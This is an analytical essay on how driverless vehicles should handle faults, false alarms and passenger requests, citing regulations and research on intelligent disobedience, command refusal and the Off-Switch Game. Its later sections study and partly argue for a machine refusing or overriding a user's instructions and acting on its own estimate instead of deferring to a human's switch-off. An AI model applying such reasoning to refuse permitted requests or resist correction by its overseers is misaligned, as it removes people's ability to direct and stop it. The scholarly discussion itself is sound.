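Redundancy helps the vehicle find faults as well as survive them. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts designs by how they respond when the main system fails. (ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.) A fail-safe design stops the vehicle at once. A fail-degraded design keeps it moving within tighter limits, for example to reach the shoulder. A fail-operational design has duplicate or alternative equipment that takes over with no loss of performance.

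The standard uses the term "controllability" for whether the people involved, usually the driver, can prevent harm when something breaks. A driverless vehicle has no such person, so the paper treats the fallback as the vehicle's built-in form of controllability. The same broken part can therefore matter more in a driverless taxi than in a family car.

Duplication helps only if the copies don't fail together. Two identical lidars on the same roof can collect the same mud, and two computers on one power supply both shut down if it fails. Using different kinds of equipment reduces this risk. Under a set of amendments to the UN text on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may have to describe responses to failure such as diversity of systems, fallback, redundancy and removal of automated functions.

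Self-diagnosis can also check for the wrong thing. Tandon and colleagues list a case from 2022 in which San Francisco police pulled over an automated vehicle that was driving at night without its headlights on. The vehicle may have had no broken parts and just never switched the headlights on, which a check for failed lamps wouldn't detect.

### Grading the fault

Once the vehicle has found a fault, it has to assess how serious the fault is. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that this depends on what the vehicle still has to do. A vehicle that only needs to reach a stop can manage with much less than one that has to keep driving.

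Stopping requires less of a faulty vehicle than finishing the trip, and the EU rules give a rough idea of how much less. They say that a vehicle making a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. At that rate, stopping takes about 7 seconds and 106 metres from 65 miles an hour, and less than 3 seconds and 16 metres from 25 miles an hour. The vehicle must be able to see, steer and brake for at least that long after the fault, and for longer if it has to cross a lane to reach the shoulder. Finishing the trip may require the same abilities for another half an hour.

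The mildest response is to finish the trip and then arrange a repair. A vehicle in degraded mode may go only as far as a place where the passenger can get out. If even that seems too risky, it pulls over, and if it can't reach the side, it stops in its lane. It can also refuse to set off. The table shows how a designer might apply these responses to the four faults, and doesn't represent any company's policy.

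| Fault | Before departure | On a city street | On a freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre pressure low but steady | Refuse until someone inflates the tyre | Finish the trip at lower speed | Leave at the next exit, then continue on streets |
| Lidar partly blocked | Refuse until someone cleans it | Slow down and avoid turns that need the missing view | Slow down and take the next exit |
| One brake circuit lost | Refuse | Pull over at the nearest kerb | Pull onto the shoulder |
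| Door open | Wait until it closes | Stop and ask the passenger to close it | Slow down and head for the shoulder |

Almost every entry depends on details. A tyre that is losing pressure quickly belongs with the brake fault, because the vehicle may soon be unable to steer to the kerb. A vehicle whose lidar has a blind spot on the left might still follow a lane safely, but it shouldn't turn across oncoming traffic.

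The brake fault is worse than it feels from inside the vehicle. Suppose that all the brakes together can slow the vehicle at 8 metres per second squared, and that each of two circuits supplies half of this. If one circuit fails, the vehicle can still brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is exactly enough for a normal minimal risk manoeuvre and lets it stop normally at traffic lights. But if a child ran out while the vehicle was travelling at 25 miles an hour, it would need about 16 metres to stop instead of 8. The stopping view seems clearly right here, because the vehicle can still pull over almost as well as before but is much less safe if it carries on.

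EU law requires the ADS to take account of the remaining braking and steering performance when either is affected. It also permits harder braking after a severe failure, though the vehicle in this example cannot brake any harder.

An open door is an unusual fault because a passenger who knows about it can often fix it in a couple of seconds. The ADS must report major failures immediately to the occupants and any operator, and warn other road users, for instance with hazard lights. If the announcement is clear, the passenger might close the door and end the emergency before the vehicle has found a place to stop.

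Grading each fault separately can miss combinations. A soft tyre and a partly blocked lidar may each be tolerable, but together on a wet night they mean that the vehicle sees hazards later and has less grip to avoid them. The vehicle has to reassess the whole driving task whenever its condition changes. It also has to respond in time. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee and colleagues (2024) as showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault.

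### Refusing to leave and stopping on the way

A vehicle that refuses to leave its depot is already in the state that a minimal risk manoeuvre is meant to reach, stationary and out of traffic, and it is close to someone who can repair it. The company can send another vehicle, and the passenger waits a little longer. A refusal at the pick-up point is more awkward, since a person alone on an empty street at 2 a.m. may be unsafe as well as delayed. Even so, she can stay where she is or walk back inside.

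A fault halfway through a trip can leave the passenger on a freeway shoulder. The vehicle has to cross traffic to get there, and then someone has to collect both passenger and vehicle. The case for stopping because of the same fault is therefore much stronger before departure than after it.

A sensible design will therefore set a stricter limit for a fault before departure than for the same fault during a trip. The vehicle may refuse to leave with a partly blocked lidar, yet drive another two kilometres if the blockage happens near the end of a trip. The limits differ because refusing to leave delays the trip, whereas stopping on the way requires a manoeuvre and a place to stop. The danger is that an operator with too few working vehicles on a Friday night will start to use the looser limit at the depot as well.

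Several rules put checks before departure. In J3016, the driver or dispatcher verifies that the vehicle is ready to operate before engaging the ADS. Under the EU regulation, the ADS must be able to determine whether its activation conditions are met, and the manufacturer's operating manual must set out the necessary checks and maintenance. A vehicle that has been in a crash may not resume normal operation until its self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe.

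The United States may also issue advice on this. In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on fleet maintenance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The consultation is open for comments until the end of July 2027.

A departure check can't detect faults that develop later, such as a puncture, so some vehicles will stop during a trip and later have to move off again. The European Commission allows this only after self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper about this transition, treats the confirmation as a task for the ADS, the operator or both. If the cause was an open door, the vehicle can continue once a working latch signal shows that the door is closed, but a vehicle that has lost a brake circuit will keep failing the self-check until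 a mechanic repairs it.

EU law allows some movement in such cases. Once the vehicle is standing still after a minimal risk manoeuvre, an operator aboard or elsewhere may ask the ADS to use its remaining abilities to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. A person may also drive it manually at that speed, including by remote control from up to 10 metres away. At 6 kilometres an hour, the vehicle covers 100 metres in a minute, which is enough to clear a junction but not a practical speed for finishing a journey. It also carries about one three-hundredth of the energy it had at 65 miles an hour. The concession is consistent with the physical argument for stopping, because a faulty vehicle is dangerous mostly when it is moving fast, and a very slow one is nearly as harmless as a stopped one.

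### What the law requires of a faulty vehicle

The EU regulation requires only some faulty vehicles to stop. If a fault "does not significantly compromise ADS performance", the ADS must respond safely, which allows for degraded mode. If a failure prevents the ADS from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

These two rules leave a large gap. A partly blocked lidar may significantly compromise the vehicle's performance without preventing it from driving, and neither rule covers whether the vehicle should then stop or continue. The manufacturer has to decide this under its general duty to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk.

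German law appears stricter. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) translates a provision that requires a vehicle to put itself into a risk-minimising state when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its operating range, or when a malfunction "impairs the performance of the autonomous driving function". That threshold is much lower than being unable to drive. Read literally, the provision would probably require a vehicle with a badly blocked lidar to end its trip, even if it could reach the next exit using its cameras and radar.

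The strictest rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds requirements for automated valet parking. These vehicles drive themselves through a parking area at no more than 30 kilometres an hour, and one that detects damage to itself must go directly to the minimal risk condition. The rule doesn't distinguish between minor and serious damage. That makes sense in a car park, the easiest place to stop, because the traffic is slow and the passengers have usually left.

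In early December 2026, the UN regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force. The UN forum had adopted it in June, but the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement still had almost two months to object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to do so. The regulation will count as adopted, and become Regulation No. 185, unless more than one-fifth of them object.

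According to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, the system must respond appropriately to failures and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A careful driver who loses a brake circuit pulls over, but one who sees a tyre-pressure warning often drives gently to the nearest garage. The comparison with a human driver therefore supports matching the response to the severity of the fault rather than always stopping.

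The UN regulation also leaves open how and where the vehicle stops. It determines when the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition (its name for the minimal risk condition), according to proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, but it could do this in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway, or in the nearest parking space. These outcomes carry very different risks, yet all of them can count as a mitigated risk condition. The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for its possible adoption in March 2027.

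### Whether there is anywhere to stop

The case for stopping depends on the vehicle being able to find a safe place. EU law requires it to stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. That place may still be dangerous, such as a live lane on a bridge with no shoulder.

Tandon and colleagues identify a related assumption, that surrounding traffic will adapt to a stationary vehicle. One of their examples is a 2024 storm in Austin, when several automated vehicles pulled over and partly blocked traffic. Pulling over was a safety response to the weather, so the problem was where the vehicles stopped.

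A vehicle can prepare for this by keeping track of the next usable shoulder or side street throughout the trip. If it loses a brake circuit just before a tunnel, it can then stop at the entrance rather than inside, where there is no room. When a minor fault makes a later stop more likely, it can also avoid roads with nowhere to pull over. With a slowly leaking tyre, for example, it might take a longer route on city streets to avoid a bridge without shoulders. Driving in degraded mode can be part of a good stop because it gives the vehicle time to reach a better place.

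Regulators may not learn much about how often this goes wrong. According to an April 2026 SAE note, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in an "unsafe location", which it doesn't define, or when the vehicle comes into conflict with others during the manoeuvre. Another SAE proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), says vehicles must aim for a safe location after leaving their design domain, whether or not a human is available as a fallback. A vehicle could apparently fail to reach one without the manufacturer having to report it on those grounds.

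Consumer Reports wants American crash and incident reports to include whether a relevant system failed, whether the vehicle started a minimal risk manoeuvre, and how many miles the fleet drove. The mileage matters because ten bad stops in a thousand miles is a much worse record than ten in ten million.

### How often the alarm is wrong

The other large assumption is that the fault detector is seldom wrong. Serious faults, like closed ramps, are so rare that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

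Suppose, hypothetically, that a fleet makes a million trips and a serious brake fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, or 100 trips. The detector catches 99 of these faults. It also gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the 999,900 trips with sound brakes, or about 1,000 trips. The fleet therefore gets about 1,099 alarms, of which only 9% are real. If every alarm stops a vehicle, the fleet stops about ten vehicles with working brakes for each one with a fault.

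The alarms are still useful, because they raise the chance of a brake fault from 0.01% to a level 900 times higher. What the vehicle should do depends on how harmful stopping is. Suppose that designers rate the harm of driving on with a real fault at 1,000, refusing to leave the depot at 1, stopping on a wide shoulder at 20, and stopping in a live freeway lane at 200. If stopping completely prevents the harm from the fault, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault exceeds that option's harm rating divided by 1,000.

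The limits are then 0.1% at the depot, 2% on the shoulder and 20% in the live lane. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real is probably false, but a vehicle at the depot should still refuse to depart, and one on the road should pull onto the shoulder. It shouldn't stop in the live lane, the most dangerous place to stop, if it can keep going to somewhere better.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The two together then confirm about 98 of the real faults and only one false alarm, though they miss one more real fault in a million trips than the first check alone. Nearly all of this improvement depends on the independence. If a tenth of the false alarms come from something that fools both checks, such as a dip in the supply voltage, about 100 of them survive the second check, and half of the confirmed alarms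 are false.

Checking also takes time, and a vehicle has more of it at a depot than on a freeway. For brief problems, though, waiting may be enough. Under the EU's parking rules, for example, a vehicle that only seems to have left its permitted area because of a temporary positioning error may continue its trip as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. A similar pause would suit a wet leaf on a lidar window, but not a sudden drop in brake pressure.

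The EU regulation requires vehicles to record some of the data needed to measure how well real detectors work. Each vehicle must record its failures, every minimal risk manoeuvre and every minimal risk condition it reaches, with the reason, time and position. Mechanics could then inspect the vehicles that stopped and count how many had nothing wrong with them. They would also have to inspect vehicles that didn't stop, because counting false alarms doesn't reveal the faults that a detector missed.

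The rule is harder to apply to doubt than to faults. A mechanic can find out afterwards whether a brake circuit leaked, but software may have low confidence about a scene in which nothing was wrong. Tandon and colleagues explain that vehicles measure uncertainty through their confidence in what they have detected, how others will move and their own planned actions. Low confidence is far more common than a broken brake, as the false alarms from Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues' work-zone detector illustrate, so designers have to choose how far confidence must fall before the vehicle stops.

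## The case for letting the passenger decide

When designers decide how uncertain a vehicle must be before it stops, they set one threshold for every passenger and every trip. A man going to dinner and a woman in labour get the same threshold, although a human taxi driver would treat them differently once either of them spoke. Supporters of passenger authority want a driverless vehicle to respond to what its passenger says, as a taxi driver would.

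The passenger has a stake in the decision because she is in the vehicle if it crashes or stops on a freeway shoulder. She may also know the fact that matters most, such as that she has chest pains or lives halfway along a road closed to through traffic.

She also loses some freedom if the vehicle keeps to its plan whatever she tells it, even if the plan is a good one. In an ordinary taxi, she could ask to get out at the next corner or take the road by the river, and the driver would usually agree. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, the official bodies that recommend changes to the law, mention a related worry in a 2018 consultation paper. Public officials must not apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore the circumstances of a case, and the legal scholar Rebecca Williams argues that algorithms should be sensitive to context too, though the Commissions admit that the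 analogy is loose.

How far the vehicle should rely on a passenger's claim of a medical emergency depends on how many such claims are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving fast to a hospital lowers a real patient's chance of dying by 1 in 200 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody outside the vehicle. If both lives count equally, hurrying is worthwhile as long as more than one claim in 500 is genuine, so the passenger doesn't have to be very convincing. But people who are merely late would soon learn which words make the vehicle hurry. If only one claim in 1,000 were genuine, the policy would kill two people outside for every patient it saved. The calculation also leaves out the ambulance, which may reach the patient sooner than she could reach the hospital and has a crew who can treat her on the way.

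Under this argument, the passenger has some authority on what the facts are, but not on how much other people's safety counts. A vehicle could act on her report of chest pains and still give a cyclist's life the same weight as hers.

### Necessity

A human driver who breaks a traffic rule in an emergency may be able to plead necessity, the defence that obeying the rule would have led to something worse. Its terms vary between countries, but *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) identifies two common requirements. The driver must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that she didn't voluntarily cause and can't otherwise avoid, and her response must be proportionate to that danger.

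The risk of missing a flight clearly fails this test. A man trying to pull the door open probably passes it, at least as a reason to cross an empty junction on a red light. Chest pains are a less clear case than they seem, because calling an ambulance may be another way to avoid the danger.

English judges are wary of a general necessity defence because, as the Law Commissions explain, they fear it would encourage defendants to claim that they had reasonably chosen the lesser of two evils. The law does allow narrower exceptions. A police officer may direct people to disobey traffic regulations if that is reasonably necessary to protect life and property. Driving on a footpath is an offence, but a court won't convict a driver who proves she did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency.

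An older ban on driving on footpaths, in an 1835 Act, has no written exceptions, so drivers depend on prosecutors to apply it sensibly. The Commissions give the example of a child who runs out so suddenly that a car cannot avoid her by braking alone. No prosecutor would use the 1835 Act against a driver who swerved onto an apparently empty pavement. A driver who failed to swerve might even be guilty of careless or dangerous driving.

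A legal defence for breaking a traffic rule works for a driver because she can act first and explain herself later. A passenger in a driverless vehicle can't act unless the vehicle gives her a way to, so the defence is almost useless to her. This seems to be the best legal argument for giving her some authority. However, it only supports authority to do what a court would excuse, and most people in a hurry don't have such an excuse.

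### What the Law Commissions asked

In their 2018 consultation paper, the Law Commissions asked when, if ever, an automated vehicle should mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through pedestrians who won't move. They had no settled view on any of these. Their 2019 analysis of the responses shows that respondents accepted rule-breaking for safety more readily than for convenience. Of the 124 who answered the pavement question, 56% would let the vehicle mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle and 52% to avoid a collision, but only 37% to keep traffic moving.

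About 60 of the 123 respondents thought automated vehicles should never speed, and a similar number would allow it in some circumstances within the tolerance set out in British police guidance. That guidance generally recommends a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles an hour, which means 35 in a 30 zone. The International Underwriting Association could accept some speeding to overtake safely instead of braking sharply, but it ruled out speeding at a user's request.

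The question about pedestrians is the closest to a passenger's emergency, because it covers cases where a hostile group surrounds the vehicle. If everyone knows that a vehicle will always stop for people, anyone can hold it in place. In one trial, pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours. Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study these encounters, argued that a vehicle can't make progress unless there is a small, credible chance that it will hit someone who refuses to move.

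One suggestion in the consultation paper was that the vehicle should edge forward only if a human occupant takes responsibility. This has some appeal because a passenger can probably tell a threatening crowd from people helping a casualty in the road, and the software may not be able to. But the passenger may not notice that the person in front of the bumper is blind or can't move quickly. About 60 of 125 respondents strongly opposed edging forward at all, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions.

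London's Metropolitan Police took a stricter view on the pavement question. It wanted vehicles to obey all relevant law, and only the "user-in-charge" to decide on any deviation. This is the Commissions' term for a person aboard who can operate the controls and is qualified and fit to drive. A driverless taxi has no such person, so under this approach nobody could decide to deviate.

The Law Commissions did not settle the three questions themselves. In their final report of January 2022, they concluded that regulators could not write a digital rule book with precise rules for every situation. They proposed a forum for developers and regulators to discuss how road rules apply, and 71 of 75 respondents agreed. The recommendation, as reproduced in a UK government policy paper, covers road rules, traffic laws and guidance such as the Highway Code, but does not mention passengers.

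### The ethical knob

A much bolder proposal would let the passenger choose how much her own life counts. Contissa and colleagues imagine a vehicle with a knob that has three settings for crashes in which somebody is bound to die. The altruistic setting sacrifices the passenger to save others, the impartial setting gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths, and the egoistic setting puts the passenger first. She could change the setting between trips, for instance when she has a child with her.

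The proposal also has a continuous version, because real crashes involve probabilities. The passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the vehicle multiplies the weight of the person at risk by the probability that this person dies, and it chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

Suppose the passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian's. If swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing her and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.30 and 0.36, so the vehicle swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 0.7 instead, the weighted risk of going straight falls to 0.28 and the vehicle goes straight. With equal weights, it would still swerve.

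The legal case for the knob depends on who is in danger. It is controversial whether the necessity defence covers a programmer who decides months ahead that a car should protect its passenger, because the programmer is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may excuse a passenger who chose the egoistic setting beforehand, because her own life is at stake. She could still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for that setting.

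Jason Millar (2015) argued that designers should leave such moral choices to users where they reasonably can. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2016) disagreed, arguing that personal settings lead to results society doesn't want, and that a compulsory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest.

The problem has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the choice that is best for themselves. A hypothetical town of a million people has ten accidents a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. Everyone rides and walks equally often. The table gives one resident's annual risk of dying in such an accident, per million.

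| Resident's own car | All other cars impartial | All other cars egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 40 |
| Egoistic | 0 | 30 |

Choosing the egoistic setting lowers the resident's own risk by 10 in a million, whatever the others do. If everyone chooses it, the town has 30 deaths a year instead of 10.

A compulsory setting would prevent this, but Contissa and colleagues point out that it could deter buyers. In surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in 2015, most people wanted others to use cars that minimised deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected them. If many refuse to buy impartial cars and keep driving themselves, and automated cars are safer overall, the compulsory setting could cause more deaths than it prevents.

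### From crashes to hurry

The prisoner's dilemma also applies fairly well to ordinary haste. Each passenger gains a minute or two from a faster car, but everyone then has to share the road with faster cars. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research agency, similarly predicted in its response to the Law Commissions that if the law allowed any tolerance above the speed limit, manufacturers would compete to use it and it would become the new limit.

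Emergencies are different because almost anyone would accept a slightly higher risk as a pedestrian in return for fast transport when their own child can't breathe. A compulsory rule that everyone has reason to accept could therefore include an exception for emergencies.

The knob itself is less suited to the demands of a passenger who is running late. It sets the weight of one life relative to another, but she is weighing her minutes against somebody else's safety, and no weight between 0 and 1 converts minutes into lives. Designers would need a separate exchange rate between time and safety, which few would want to publish.

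The knob also has to be set beforehand because a crash leaves no time for discussion. Most urgent requests leave enough time for the vehicle to ask what is wrong, offer to call an ambulance, or suggest a quicker route. The vehicle can usually wait as well, while the knob matters only once harm is unavoidable. These alternatives make necessity harder to plead, since it requires a danger that the person cannot otherwise avoid.

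### Haste as a setting

Drivers of partly automated cars can already take over when they are in a hurry. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-supervised systems. Some switched off the more advanced system when they were in a hurry because it drove more slowly and carefully than they did. One said that it was great at obeying the laws, but that they were sometimes running late. The interviewees were mostly male enthusiasts recruited through online forums, so their habits may not be typical.

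Nobody in a Level 4 taxi can take over like this, so an impatient passenger can only make a request or change a setting. Tesla's driver-supervised software already has such settings. In October 2025 the company added a speed profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing Hurry profile. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and stressed that the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, but a Level 4 taxi has no driver to hold responsible.

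Speech lets passengers make less direct requests. Talk2Drive, which Can Cui and colleagues first described in 2023, used a large language model to turn spoken remarks into driving instructions, whether the speaker plainly asked to go faster or only hinted at being in a hurry. The team tested it on a real car with a human driver who could take over. When the system stored a person's earlier preferences, takeovers fell by up to 65.2% compared with the version that had no memory. This suggests that the car drove more as its occupant liked, but it doesn't show that other road users were any safer.

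Language models are probably better suited to this job than to steering, because a delay of a few seconds, like the one that limits SAGE at freeway speed, is acceptable for a change of driving style.

When a passenger says she is in a hurry, a sensible system would first try a better route or a drop-off on the same side of the street as her destination. Either may save her several minutes with little extra risk to anyone. Following the car in front more closely is a poor choice. At 65 miles an hour, cutting the gap from 2 seconds to 1.5 brings the vehicle about 15 metres closer to that car, and in steady traffic the passenger arrives only half a second earlier.

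### Her own car or a hired one

A passenger has a stronger claim to control a car she owns than a taxi. She is normally her own car's "user" in J3016's sense, whereas in a taxi fleet the user is the dispatching company. An owner can reasonably accept scratched paint to get down a narrow farm track, but a taxi passenger who asks for the same thing is risking damage to a car that belongs to someone else.

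The owner also keeps the car for years, so she can learn its settings and pay the higher insurance premium that a riskier setting might bring. A taxi passenger may have only ten minutes with an unfamiliar menu. The taxi company has to answer to regulators for how its fleet behaves, so it has good reason to give every passenger the same driving limits.

But owning a car doesn't give anyone a greater right to endanger a cyclist. Ownership may even increase the pressure to do so, because manufacturers have to please buyers. Fox told the Law Commissions that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown some interest in making its vehicles behave that way. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, doubted whether buyers should choose a car's ethical system along with its paint colour and interior trim. The National Franchised Dealers Association was less concerned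 and expected competition to improve the choices on offer.

### The people outside

The main objection to passenger authority is that other road users have not consented to it. Driving at 35 miles an hour instead of 30 saves a passenger at most 51 seconds over three miles, but the vehicle has 36% more kinetic energy if it hits a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the faster trip.

Taken strictly, though, this objection would also rule out human driving, since cyclists never agreed to share the road with drivers in a hurry. The law limits how much danger anyone may create and lets people choose within those limits without getting each other's consent. A passenger who asks for a quicker route or faster acceleration within the law is asking for what drivers already do. She needs a special justification, such as an emergency, only when she wants to exceed the legal limits.

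The passenger might offer to take the blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If one wrongly overrode the other's correct decision, people blamed whichever one had intervened, human or machine, about equally. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. In one experiment, the average rating of blame and responsibility for the machine side fell from about 76 in a fully automated car to 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it.

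The experiments were about shared driving, not passengers' requests, but they suggest that giving passengers an override could shift blame away from a company whose vehicle had also made a mistake. The passenger's acceptance of blame also does nothing to protect the pedestrian, who may not even get compensation if the passenger can't pay.

A more modest reply limits her authority to risks she alone bears. She could choose to travel with a broken airbag at her own seat, or get out in a street the company considers unsafe. If the vehicle can stop without blocking anyone, she could also insist on leaving it early. This category is fairly small, because most of what a moving vehicle does affects people outside it. It excludes driving on a soft tyre or turning fast across a cycle lane, since both could endanger others.

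The resident on the closed street has a better claim than this limit suggests, even though driving there puts the road crew at some risk as well as her. The sign already allows residents through, and she is only telling the vehicle that she lives there. The vehicle can check her destination, enter slowly, and still stop at the roadworks.

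## The case for a vehicle that may refuse its passenger

A vehicle that checks whether its passenger lives on a closed street must be able to refuse her if she doesn't. Supporters of safety refusal want it to be able to refuse any request that would have an unsafe or unlawful result, mainly because road crews and cyclists have no say in what the passenger asks for. She may also be wrong about her own safety, for instance if she wants to open her door into traffic that the vehicle has detected and she hasn't.

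Guide dogs learn to disobey commands that would lead their owners into danger. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) borrows the term for artificial teammates. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog at a pedestrian crossing. The light is green and the blind owner tells the robot to go, but a driver is running the red light, so the robot should refuse.

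Almost everything in this example favours refusal. The robot has detected a car that the robot's owner cannot see. She would surely agree to wait if she knew about the car, and waiting on the pavement delays her by a few seconds. But a taxi passenger can look out of the window and may understand the scene better than the software. The passenger may still want to go on after hearing why the vehicle refused, and the vehicle may have to wait for an answer in a traffic lane.

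### Five tests for a command

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. For a passenger who says "Drive round those cones", they would work roughly as follows.

1. Knowledge: does the software know how to plan such a path?
2. Capacity: can the vehicle physically follow it, with its brakes and sensors in their present state?
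3. Priority and timing: can it do so now, or does something else come first?
4. Social role: does this person's role oblige the vehicle to do as she asks?
5. Permissibility: would the manoeuvre break a legal or ethical principle?

Most machines that refuse a command do so because of the first two tests. The fourth is important in a taxi, where a passenger, a police officer and a dispatcher may all give instructions. Briggs and Scheutz's robot accepts some goals only from administrators, not from supervisors. A taxi could similarly accept a new destination from its passenger but follow a path through cones only on instructions from an officer, a road worker or the company's remote staff.

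For the fifth test, the robot has one safety principle, which lets it decline any action that could harm someone, including itself. That works for a small robot on a table, but a car could harm someone whenever it moves, so it would need a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm must be before it refuses.

In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on, so the robot declined and gave that as the reason. It declined again when the person repeated the command, but walked after the person said "I will catch you" and gave the command once more. The demonstration was a proof of concept with partly hand-written explanations, and Briggs and Scheutz left systematic tests for later.

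### Which refusals a passenger may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues think that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that people should sometimes be able to overrule it. The table shows whether they would let a user overrule each ground for refusal, with a taxi example for each. The U-turn and off-road trip examples are theirs.

| Ground for refusal | May the user overrule it? | Example in a taxi |
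|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | Driving on with an empty battery |
| Danger to the user | Yes | Letting her out on an icy pavement |
| Danger to surroundings, including other people | No | Driving through a work crew |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | Going off-road to reach her destination |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes | Making an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Skipping a planned battery charge |

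In one example, a passenger orders an illegal U-turn to get to hospital faster. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. In another, a passenger wants the same turn just to arrive sooner, and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn would still be illegal. Both refusals are based on illegality, so according to the table, both passengers could overrule them.

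But many U-turns are illegal because drivers there can't see oncoming traffic in time. Such a turn is both unlawful and dangerous to others, so it fits two rows of the table, one that lets the passenger overrule the refusal and one that doesn't. Slavkovik and colleagues don't say which row applies.

They are strict about danger to others because bystanders cannot consent to the risk or veto it. That is equally true when the dangerous manoeuvre is also illegal, so the stricter row should apply. Their suggested order of checks would have this effect, because the machine checks safety before legality. A dangerous U-turn fails the safety check, so a passenger's power to set aside the law wouldn't help her. If the vehicle's sensors show that the road is clear in both directions, only the legal objection is left, and a hospital trip might be a good enough reason to overrule it.

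Under this reading, passengers have much less power than the table suggests. A passenger could perhaps make the vehicle stop briefly in an empty no-stopping zone because she feels sick, but she couldn't make it exceed the speed limit past a school. The reading also needs a threshold for danger, since even a careful U-turn on a quiet street carries some risk.

The table and the text are also inconsistent about danger to the user herself. In discussing the robot guide dog, Slavkovik and colleagues write that the user should have no choice when obeying her would directly and seriously harm her or someone else. Later they argue that she should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only her, and the table matches this second view. The difference may depend on what she knows. They mention a surgeon who considers a risky approach necessary and understands the risk, whereas the dog's blind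 owner doesn't know that a car is coming. A vehicle could therefore refuse until it has told the passenger about the danger, then let her decide, provided nobody else is at risk.

Slavkovik and colleagues let the user overrule a refusal based on a law or social norm only if she understands that she is causing a violation and accepts liability for it. Accepting liability doesn't make the manoeuvre any safer, though. They base the user's power on the idea that machines are tools for carrying out people's will. But a taxi belongs to a company, not its passenger, and they themselves ask who is entitled to damage the machine.

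### When to defer to someone who makes mistakes

These tests don't settle how often the vehicle should trust the passenger's judgement over its own estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

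If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. She lets good actions go ahead and blocks bad ones, so her choice gives the robot information that it lacked. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The first term is the value of asking her, and the second is the best the robot can do by itself.

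Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs more often when less is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting then becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its real value rises. The second term is how strongly the robot leans one way, multiplied by the chance that the person overrules it. A robot should therefore defer when it is unsure and the person is reliable, and act on its own estimate when it has strong evidence and the person is erratic.

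Their example of the second situation is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. What the car should do is clear, and the toddler couldn't recognise a driving problem or respond to it sensibly, so giving him a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the issue is the passenger's ability to reason.

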